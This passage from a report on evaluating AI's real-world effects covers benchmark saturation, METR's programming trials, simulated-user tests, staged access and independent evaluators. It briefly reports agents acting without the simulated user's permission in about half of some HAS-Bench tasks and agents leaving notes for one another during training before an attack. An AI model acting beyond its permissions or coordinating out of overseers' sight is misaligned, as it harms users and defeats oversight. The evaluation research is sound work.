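| METR's survey | February–April 2026 | May 2026 | a few weeks | less than 1 |

Journal publication caused much of Bean's delay. A preliminary version, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, appeared in April 2025, so people who followed the field could read the main results after about six months. But the models had changed a lot by the time the final paper came out. On Epoch's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the final paper, scores 156.

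The seven-week figure exaggerates how fast a study goes out of date. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. A model that loses first place can also stay in use for a long time. For example, when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, it passes the request to the older Opus 5.

Findings about people probably go out of date more slowly than findings about models, because a patient who leaves out an important symptom will probably keep doing so until the software includes a prompt for it.

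METR's survey was the fastest method in the table because it only asked people what they thought. That also makes it the least reliable, since programmers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

Tests without human participants are faster, but models can outgrow them. METR measures progress by an agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. "Length" means how long a human expert needs for the task, not how long the agent takes. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, in which the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

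1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The estimate is reliable only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. Suppose β is 1 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. An agent that completes six of ten such tasks has an estimated horizon of 24 hours. If it completes eight, the estimate is 64 hours, so two lucky results would more than double it.

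METR's own suite reached this point in 2026. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a week later, solved some of its hardest tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May, METR added a notice to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

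Harder tasks take time to make. METR hires professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and evaluators who needed 16-hour tasks will need 128-hour ones. A single human attempt at such a task would take more than three working weeks.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026, more than six months after the notice. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations,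 none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these leave room for models to improve, but software cannot easily score them, so each new model creates more work for human judges.

Faulty questions can also make a benchmark useless. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, was released by OpenAI in August 2024 as a checked version of an older benchmark. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 because of an audit described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16%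 of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%, while one that had memorized the published solutions could have scored higher.

Evaluators are producing new tests quickly. Epoch AI added 22 benchmarks to those it tracks in little more than a month, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It also launched MirrorCode, built with METR, in which agents work for weeks to recreate existing programs. The best model had scored 56% by July. But the subjects Epoch lists for its additions, such as cybersecurity, forecasting and physics, mostly concern what models and agents can do alone, so new benchmarks of this kind do little to shorten the wait for studies of people using models.

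Staff and money also limit how much evaluators can test. METR has 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, because staff have to set up the harness, rerun failed attempts and check for cheating. Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all from April 2026, among the models it had not yet measured. Chen and colleagues report that testing several of the agents on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, excluding engineers' time. They also note that leading laboratories now release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how an agent reached its result.

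### Uses that appear after the test

Developers can often create a new application by writing a harness, or just a new instruction, for an existing model, and people can start using it the same day. An evaluator who wants to know its effects still has to design a study and find participants. Evaluators also have too many combinations to test. Five models, five harnesses and four kinds of user make 100, and because these factors interact, a good result for one combination may not hold for another.

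Programming changed in this way while METR was studying it. METR collected the data for its first trial between February and June 2025. Respondents to its early 2026 survey had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, but coding agents for only seven. This means the average respondent started using agents between about July and September 2025, just after the trial ended. By the time of the survey, half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The sample was not representative, since many respondents came from METR's own networks and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. But use also appears substantial beyond the survey, since METR put Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at about 4% in early 2026.

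Personal agents spread even faster. OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in ShellBench, is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, published at the end of January 2026, its creator Peter Steinberger wrote that he had started it as a weekend project two months earlier. More than 100,000 GitHub users had already bookmarked it, and its website had attracted two million visitors in a week. These figures measure interest rather than regular use, but the interest was there months before ShellBench appeared in November.

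Effects can also appear before a trial can measure them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The timing does not prove that AI found them, but a study that took as long as Hong's would still have been months from publication.

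New uses can also make an old measure less meaningful. Programmers who have agents take on tasks they would not have bothered with before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. The dashboard might have taken days without AI, so the programmer is now much faster at that task, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. METR therefore asked its respondents about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. A trial that measures only time per task would not show this difference.

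### When nobody wants to join the control group

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to find out whether newer tools had changed its earlier result, a 19% slowdown when programmers used AI. METR used the same design, randomly deciding for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The second trial included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience, and the new recruits included people who worked on smaller and less mature projects.

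| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative figures mean that tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up. METR still believes, mainly because of what participants told its staff, that programmers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those in its first trial.

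METR was more concerned that the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A trial underestimates the time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks where it would help most. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five, an average saving of 35%. If she holds back three of the tasks with the large saving, the average in the trial falls to about 24%. If she holds back all five, it falls to 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it only applies to the tasks she submits.

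Abandoned tasks may have distorted the result in the same direction. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the control group, and one finished none of their control tasks. If they gave up mainly on long tasks, the control tasks that remained were unusually quick, which would make AI look less useful. Errors in timekeeping could have distorted the result in either direction. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so counting the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was. It would look faster if they counted too little of the time they spent supervising the agent.

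Lower pay is another possible reason people avoided the control group. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. A programmer who would do a tedious task by hand for $150 an hour might refuse for $50, even if AI had not improved. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that lower pay probably contributed. But pay and expectations changed together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

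METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up, because programmers held back tasks they thought AI would speed up most. But if they are still as poor at judging AI's effect as they were in the first trial, those tasks may not have been the ones with the largest savings, and the bias would be smaller than METR thinks.

A control group also becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it costs $100 in one group and $1,000 in the other. METR could randomly assign people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent people from choosing what to submit, but those tasks might differ from their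 normal work.

METR has since relied on methods without a control group. In the survey it published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

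In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week study of Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures measure different things, but someone who took the employees' estimates as the speed-up of the whole company would expect a much larger one than the benchmarks show.

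Outsiders cannot repeat much of this work because it depended on internal data and on models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also removed parts of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's conclusions harder to check but argues that the missing details could help others go faster.

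### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of the model, doubt that AI will change society as quickly as its benchmark scores rise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. The last two steps depend on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to study a system before many people depend on it.

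In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. Agents may also do less in real work than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. He finds that the length of the tasks agents at OpenAI could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

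Consumers can start using a chatbot without a budget or anyone's approval. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues report that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, less than three years after its launch. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. A survey of firms would miss most of that use, including when people ask about their health or confide in a chatbot every evening.

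Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people who try AI use it only occasionally. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Such light use is a good reason to expect a modest effect on the economy so far. It is a weaker reason to discount harms that can happen in one conversation, such as bad advice about a haemorrhage, or harms to the few people who use a chatbot for hours a day.

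How long evaluators have to test an AI system depends on how it is used. A hospital that has to approve new software can wait for a trial, and the trials in Kenya and Nigeria show that researchers can still find clinicians who work without AI. But METR struggled to find a control group of programmers, even though most American firms had not adopted AI. Firms without AI are also an imperfect comparison for firms with it, because they may differ in size, industry or skill.

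AI products keep changing even when firms are slow to adopt them. At the recent rate, the top model on Epoch's index would change about 15 times during a two-year study of firms. The results would still be useful to a firm that kept the same version throughout, but most firms that adopted AI after reading the study would be buying a different product from the one studied.

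## Ways to predict effects better: simulated users, trials and monitoring

A developer who cannot wait two years for a trial can have a language model play the user. The test takes days and costs little to repeat after an update, but its results are reliable only if the model imitates real users well. Tests with real people take longer, and monitoring real use usually provides no control group.

### Simulated users

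To build a *simulated user*, testers tell a language model who to play, what that person wants and knows, and how patient or talkative to be. The simulated user then talks to the model or agent being tested, and software or another language model scores the result.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 397 tasks from existing benchmarks in this way. The tasks cover customer service for shops, phone companies and airlines, as well as coding, research and bargaining. In one, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later. An agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin and made the change without asking. When the agent could talk to the simulated customer, it asked about the cabin and got permission before rebooking.

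GPT-4.1 played the person and also judged the results. The table shows the share of coding and research tasks that five agents completed:

| | Coding, alone | Coding, with partner | Research, alone | Research, with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.1% | 52.2% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5% | 44.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.1% | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 28.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
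| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Testing the agents alone would have missed how their results changed with a partner. On coding, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13 points below GPT-4.1 when both worked alone, but matched it when they had partners. On the 30 research tasks, DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly above GPT-4.1 when both worked alone, but 47 points below it when they had partners. Claude Sonnet 4 failed every research task with a partner, apparently because it usually submitted a finished proposal after hardly consulting its partner.

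HAS-Bench measures what a person adds to an agent. It has no condition in which the person works alone, so it cannot measure uplift. Testers could simulate that condition too, but the result would then depend on how well a language model imitates a person working without help.

Simulation is most useful for changing one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues varied whether the simulated person could answer questions, comment on drafts, approve actions or do all three. On tasks with actions that needed permission, agents never acted without it when the person could only approve or refuse. They stayed within their permissions in 97% of tasks when the person could do all three, but in only 54% when the person could only comment and 51% when the person could only answer questions. In another comparison, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point in the conversation. Agents then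 solved 27 coding and research tasks that they had failed with the usual back-and-forth, but failed 13 that they had solved. Results like these suggest designs worth trying with people.

The choice of simulated user can matter more than the choice of model. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated user one of three personalities in each field. Success varied between personalities by 63 points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but by less than 7 in the customer-service fields. A developer who sees such a range still does not know how many real users resemble each personality.

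The two GPT-4.1 models also gained the most when GPT-4.1 played their partner. They may be better at working with people, or models from the same family may work well together. Testers can check this by having a different model play the person, as Wu and colleagues did on a subset of tasks. But changing the model does not help if all language models are unrealistic in the same ways when they play people. The simulated users in Bean's medical trial and in ChatBench both did much better than the people they stood for.

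A gain in simulated conversations may also be too small for people to notice. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied four ways to improve a model's *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Two add instructions to the prompt and two train the model further. These methods raise scores on the usual tests, in which a model reads a story and answers multiple-choice questions about the characters.

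In simulated work on mathematics, coding and editing, neither the two prompts nor the two kinds of training brought a statistically significant improvement. In one set of simulated counselling conversations, both prompts significantly raised GPT-4o's average score, from 7.37 to 7.58. Both kinds of training lowered the ethics scores of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, by up to 0.40 points.

Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem such as academic pressure and rank anonymous answers from several versions of a model. The four versions of GPT-4o had average ranks between 2.43 and 2.56, where random ranking would average 2.5. The unmodified model came third with 2.53. Only about half of the participants ranked these versions, so the study could have missed a slight preference. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the prompts' effect, but its significant result was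 little help in predicting whether users would care.

### Checking a simulation against people

Researchers often validate a simulation by repeating a published experiment with simulated participants. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that a simulation can pass this check without predicting anything.

Suppose the human experiment found an effect b with a standard error SE, which measures its uncertainty. The simulation passes if the 90% interval for the difference between its effect and the human one lies within a margin ±δ. Someone who skipped the simulation and always predicted an effect of zero would pass whenever

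|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

One experiment told people that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. The message changed their intention to speak up about it by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. For a prediction of zero, the error plus 1.645 standard errors is 0.053. This is below the margin of 0.10 that Shao and colleagues had set, so a prediction of zero was certain to pass before they ran any model.

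They applied the same check to GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, which another team had published. Across 156 comparisons, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.81. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, but always predicting zero passed on 72, including 42 of the same ones. The evidence that GPT-4 predicted something comes from the other 16 comparisons it passed, because a simulation that ignored the treatment would have passed on only about 1.6 comparisons where predicting zero failed.

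Simulated respondents can also match real people on one outcome and miss on another. In the global-warming experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 played each respondent using that person's earlier answers. The message changed the simulated respondents' intentions by 0.028 standard deviations, close enough to the human 0.007 to pass. But it changed real people's beliefs about others' views by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated respondents' by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much.

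Shao and colleagues also simulated group discussions. In the original experiment, each member of a five-person group knew some facts that the others did not, and a language model acted as facilitator in half of the 140 groups used for comparison. Groups with a facilitator brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without one, with a standard error of 0.81. In the simulation, one model played all five members. Groups with a facilitator then brought up 1.02 more facts when that model was Sonnet, 1.39 more when it was Qwen and 1.79 fewer when it was Mistral.

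Sonnet's effect was small partly because its simulated members already shared an average of 27.2 facts without a facilitator. A facilitator could therefore add at most 2.8 on average, less than the human effect. A simulation in which everybody volunteers what they know cannot show the full benefit of a tool that prompts people to share information, such as a medical chatbot that asks about symptoms.

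The human experiment also limits how precisely researchers can check a simulation. They cannot show a match closer than 1.33 facts (1.645 × 0.81), however many simulated groups they run. Halving that limit would take four times as many human groups.

Then there is the scoring. GPT-4o counted the facts in the simulated discussions. To check its counts, a research assistant who did not know which model or condition each discussion came from coded messages from 15 groups. The errors below are the assistant's count minus GPT-4o's:

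| | Groups | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no facilitator | 3 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Mistral, facilitator | 2 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Sonnet and Qwen | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All groups | 15 | −1 | −0.07 |

The two counts agreed exactly in 12 of the 15 groups, and the average error was only −0.07 facts. For Mistral, however, GPT-4o counted an average of 0.50 facts too many without the facilitator and 0.67 too few with it. These errors nearly cancel in the overall average, but they add up to 0.50 − (−0.67) = 1.17 facts in the facilitator's effect, because that effect is the difference between the averages with and without the facilitator. If the same average errors occurred across all 140 Mistral groups, the true effect would be −1.79 + 1.17 = −0.62 facts, about a third of the reported size.

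Five groups are far too few to establish that correction, and the assistant coded only the members' messages, not the facilitator's. The arithmetic still applies to any trial that uses a language model as judge, so an evaluator has to check the judge separately in the group with AI and the group without it.

### Testing assumptions in stages

Few organisations can run a trial for every version of a product, so it makes sense to try the cheap tests first. Raman and colleagues, who divided the gap in Bean's trial into three parts, propose a procedure for this. First, the designers of a benchmark fill in a *BenchmarkCard*, stating who wrote the examples, whether the examples contain all the necessary information, whether the model answers in one turn, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. Anyone who wants to use the model then notes which of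 these conditions will hold in practice.

Raman and colleagues fill in the card themselves for the benchmark in Bean's trial. Physicians with an average of 24 years' experience wrote and reviewed the cases, whereas patients describe their own symptoms. Four of the five conditions fail for patients, and the fifth, complete information, holds only partly.

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. Raman and colleagues leave it to practitioners to decide how large a gap is acceptable, so the stopping rules in this table are invented:

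| Stage | Assumption tested | Data needed | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the card with the clinic | The benchmark covers the decision that patients face | The card and the model's score | The model alone chooses the right level of care in fewer than 90% of cases |
| 2. Collect conversations | The people who supply them resemble the clinic's patients | Several hundred conversations, with consent | Hardly any older patients take part |
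| 3. Test the conversations | Patients' wording and repeated turns do not reduce accuracy | Doctors' judgement of the right advice in each conversation | Accuracy falls by more than 5 points, or the chatbot misses an emergency |
| 4. Rank the remaining assumptions | Patients follow the advice, and following it improves their health | Earlier trials and clinicians' judgement | An important assumption has no support and the clinic cannot test it |
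| 5. Test decisions and outcomes | The most important assumptions from stage 4 | A randomised trial against patients' usual sources of advice | Patients with the chatbot decide no better than the control group |

The models in Bean's trial would have failed at the first stage, because they chose the right level of care in only 56% of cases even when given the full scenario. They scored 95% at naming conditions, so the clinic would have had to go on to later stages to test that task. Stage 3 might take a few weeks, and stage 5 would probably take months, because detecting a rise in correct decisions from 44% to 54% requires about 400 people per group.

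Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this costs too much by noting that the early tests need only a few samples. A small sample is enough for common problems but gives little reassurance about rare ones. If the chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a problem that common would go unseen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

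Small losses can also add up across stages. A developer who accepts a 10% loss at each of four stages ends up with 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the original performance. Setting a limit on the total loss as well is safer. If the clinic changes the chatbot after it fails a stage, the clinic should repeat the earlier stages, because the change may have made something else worse.

The clinic can sometimes change the service so that an assumption holds. For example, it could send reminders if patients forget the advice. It can also measure a substitute for the real outcome, as drug trials sometimes do when they measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks. This works only if earlier research has linked the substitute to patients' health. Clinicians' approval of the notes was a poor substitute in the Nigerian and Kenyan trials.

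Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions. Raman and colleagues also suggest a public database of trials and tested assumptions, which would let a small clinic skip some of the work if a similar clinic had already done it.

### Field testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several kinds of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels. In *model testing*, evaluators use fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it as they normally would. Schwartz and colleagues explain that red teaming finds failures and field testing shows how far they occur in regular use.

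Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot used harmless tasks in place of riskier ones. Discussing television series without revealing the plot stood in for handling private or dangerous information. A meal-planning task tested whether applications respect personal requirements, and a travel-planning task tested whether they state falsehoods confidently.

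The results in NIST (2025) include example risk scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The columns are not comparable, because each is a different application with a different task. The rows also combine partly different sets of questions. But all three levels include the question of whether the application broke its rules, and on it the meal planner scored 5.33 with fixed prompts and 2.50 in field testing. The fixed prompts may have been unusually awkward, since one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

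In these examples, each application's overall score equals the highest of its three levels, so the meal planner's score of 6.30 comes entirely from a list of eight prompts. Using the highest level is a cautious way to score risk, but it is a poor estimate of what typical users will experience.

Users and trained annotators also disagreed. In field testing, users' answers gave the travel planner a lower risk score than annotators' labels did (1.67 against 3.06), but gave the television application a higher one (5.00 against 3.58). Someone who has not yet left home may not notice that a suggested route is wrong, but a viewer readily notices a spoiler. In 111 of 741 judgements (15%), the annotators could not determine whether an application had broken its rules.

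In an early overview, NIST expected several thousand participants, several sessions each, and control conditions. The pilot was much smaller, with 508 annotated dialogues across all three levels of testing. Field testers worked on set tasks, and because everyone used an application, the pilot could not measure uplift. NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which is weaker evidence than whether they cooked it.

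The report came about 18 months after the plan. Since then, NIST has mostly worked on guidance. It lists a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, and NIST (2026) invited comments until 6 October on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon. A notice by UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes the framework as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own risks and aims. Such guidance may make field tests easier to run, but it does not yet show how well they predict what happens after release.

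### Monitoring after release

Once people use a model, its developer can study their conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations without personal details, group similar ones and give each group a title. It leaves out groups that are too small. Analysts can then see what people use the model for without reading individual chats. The Anthropic Economic Index uses this method to match conversations with the tasks of different occupations.

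Such a system can reveal a new use within days, including uses that nobody thought to test. What it cannot reveal is what people would have done without the model. Suppose the imaginary tax service finds that 100,000 filers asked it about a deduction and, by linking their chats to their returns, that 80% of them got it right. The benefit depends on a number that appears nowhere in the records:

| Share who would have got it right anyway | Effect of the service |
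|---|---|
| 40% | 40,000 more correct returns |
| 78% | 2,000 more correct returns |
| 85% | 5,000 fewer correct returns |

Comparing users with non-users does not solve this problem, because people who seek help may have more complicated taxes. Most usage data also stop when the conversation ends. Clio could show that many people asked about headaches, but not how many of them went to hospital.

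*Incident reports* cover some of what happens afterwards. They start with a harm someone noticed, and a good investigation can establish what caused it, as METR's did for the attack on Hugging Face. But a report exists only if someone connects the harm to the model. If a patient with a brain haemorrhage follows a chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room, the hospital may never learn about the chatbot. Gradual effects, such as a lost skill, may never produce an incident.

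Incident counts are also hard to interpret without counts of use. If reports double while use triples, reports per use have fallen by a third. People may also have become more or less likely to report incidents.

With *staged access*, a developer releases a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from common problems, but rare ones can go unnoticed in a small group, and the first users may be unusual. For example, Anthropic gives approved research organisations access to Mythos, and their experience is weak evidence of how the public would use it. A small group also cannot reveal an effect that depends on millions of people using the same model.

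Staged access can show what effect a tool has if the developer assigns the early places at random. Suppose 60% of the filers who get a place use the tax service, while 10% of those who don't get one use a similar tool. If 73% of the first group and 70% of the second file correctly, the offer raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The offer changed whether people used such a tool for only half of them (60% minus 10%), so the gain for those people was 3/0.5, or 6 points. This assumes that the offer affected returns only through use of the tool. Nobody has to agree to work without AI, so it is easier to find a control group than it was in METR's second trial. However, as more of the control group finds other tools, the difference in use shrinks and the estimate becomes less precise.

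### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside monitoring misses models that a company uses only internally. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that laboratories let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

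METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research depended on such access. METR arrived at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator there since May might have seen agents leaving notes for one another during training, two months before the attack.

A company that gives evaluators access can still remove parts of their report, as Anthropic did with METR's, so access alone does not make evaluators fully independent. The pledges will matter more if evaluators can decide what to examine and say publicly when a company refuses to allow it. Evaluators also need enough staff to cover several laboratories at once.

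Evaluators inside an AI company are well placed to study how agents behave and how AI changes the company's own work. But they have no advantage over outsiders in finding out whether patients understand a chatbot's advice, unless the company gives them usage data or lets them run trials with its customers.

### Choosing a method

The times in this table are rough estimates and exclude the wait for publication:

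| Method | Speed | Realism | Ability to show cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Days | Low, unless checked against people | Only for the simulated people |
| Randomised trial | Months | Medium to high, depending on the tasks | High, for the people and version studied |
| Field test without a control group | Weeks to months | Medium to high | Low |
| Usage monitoring | Days, but only after release | High for conversations, low for what follows | Low |
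| Incident reports | Days to years after the harm | High | Sometimes high for one case, low for overall rates |
| Staged access | Weeks to months | High for the first users | High if chance decides who goes first, otherwise low |
| Evaluators inside a laboratory | Weeks to months | High for the company's own work | Depends on the study they can run |

Checking fast simulations against a slower trial can make them more trustworthy. The clinic could run one trial with 800 patients and check whether simulated patients reproduce the results both with and without the chatbot. If they do, the clinic could use simulation to screen small changes, such as a new opening question. A new trial would make sense for changes that could alter how patients behave, such as letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations. The clinic would also need to recheck the simulation after replacing the model that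 plays the patients, since the new simulated patients might forget fewer symptoms.
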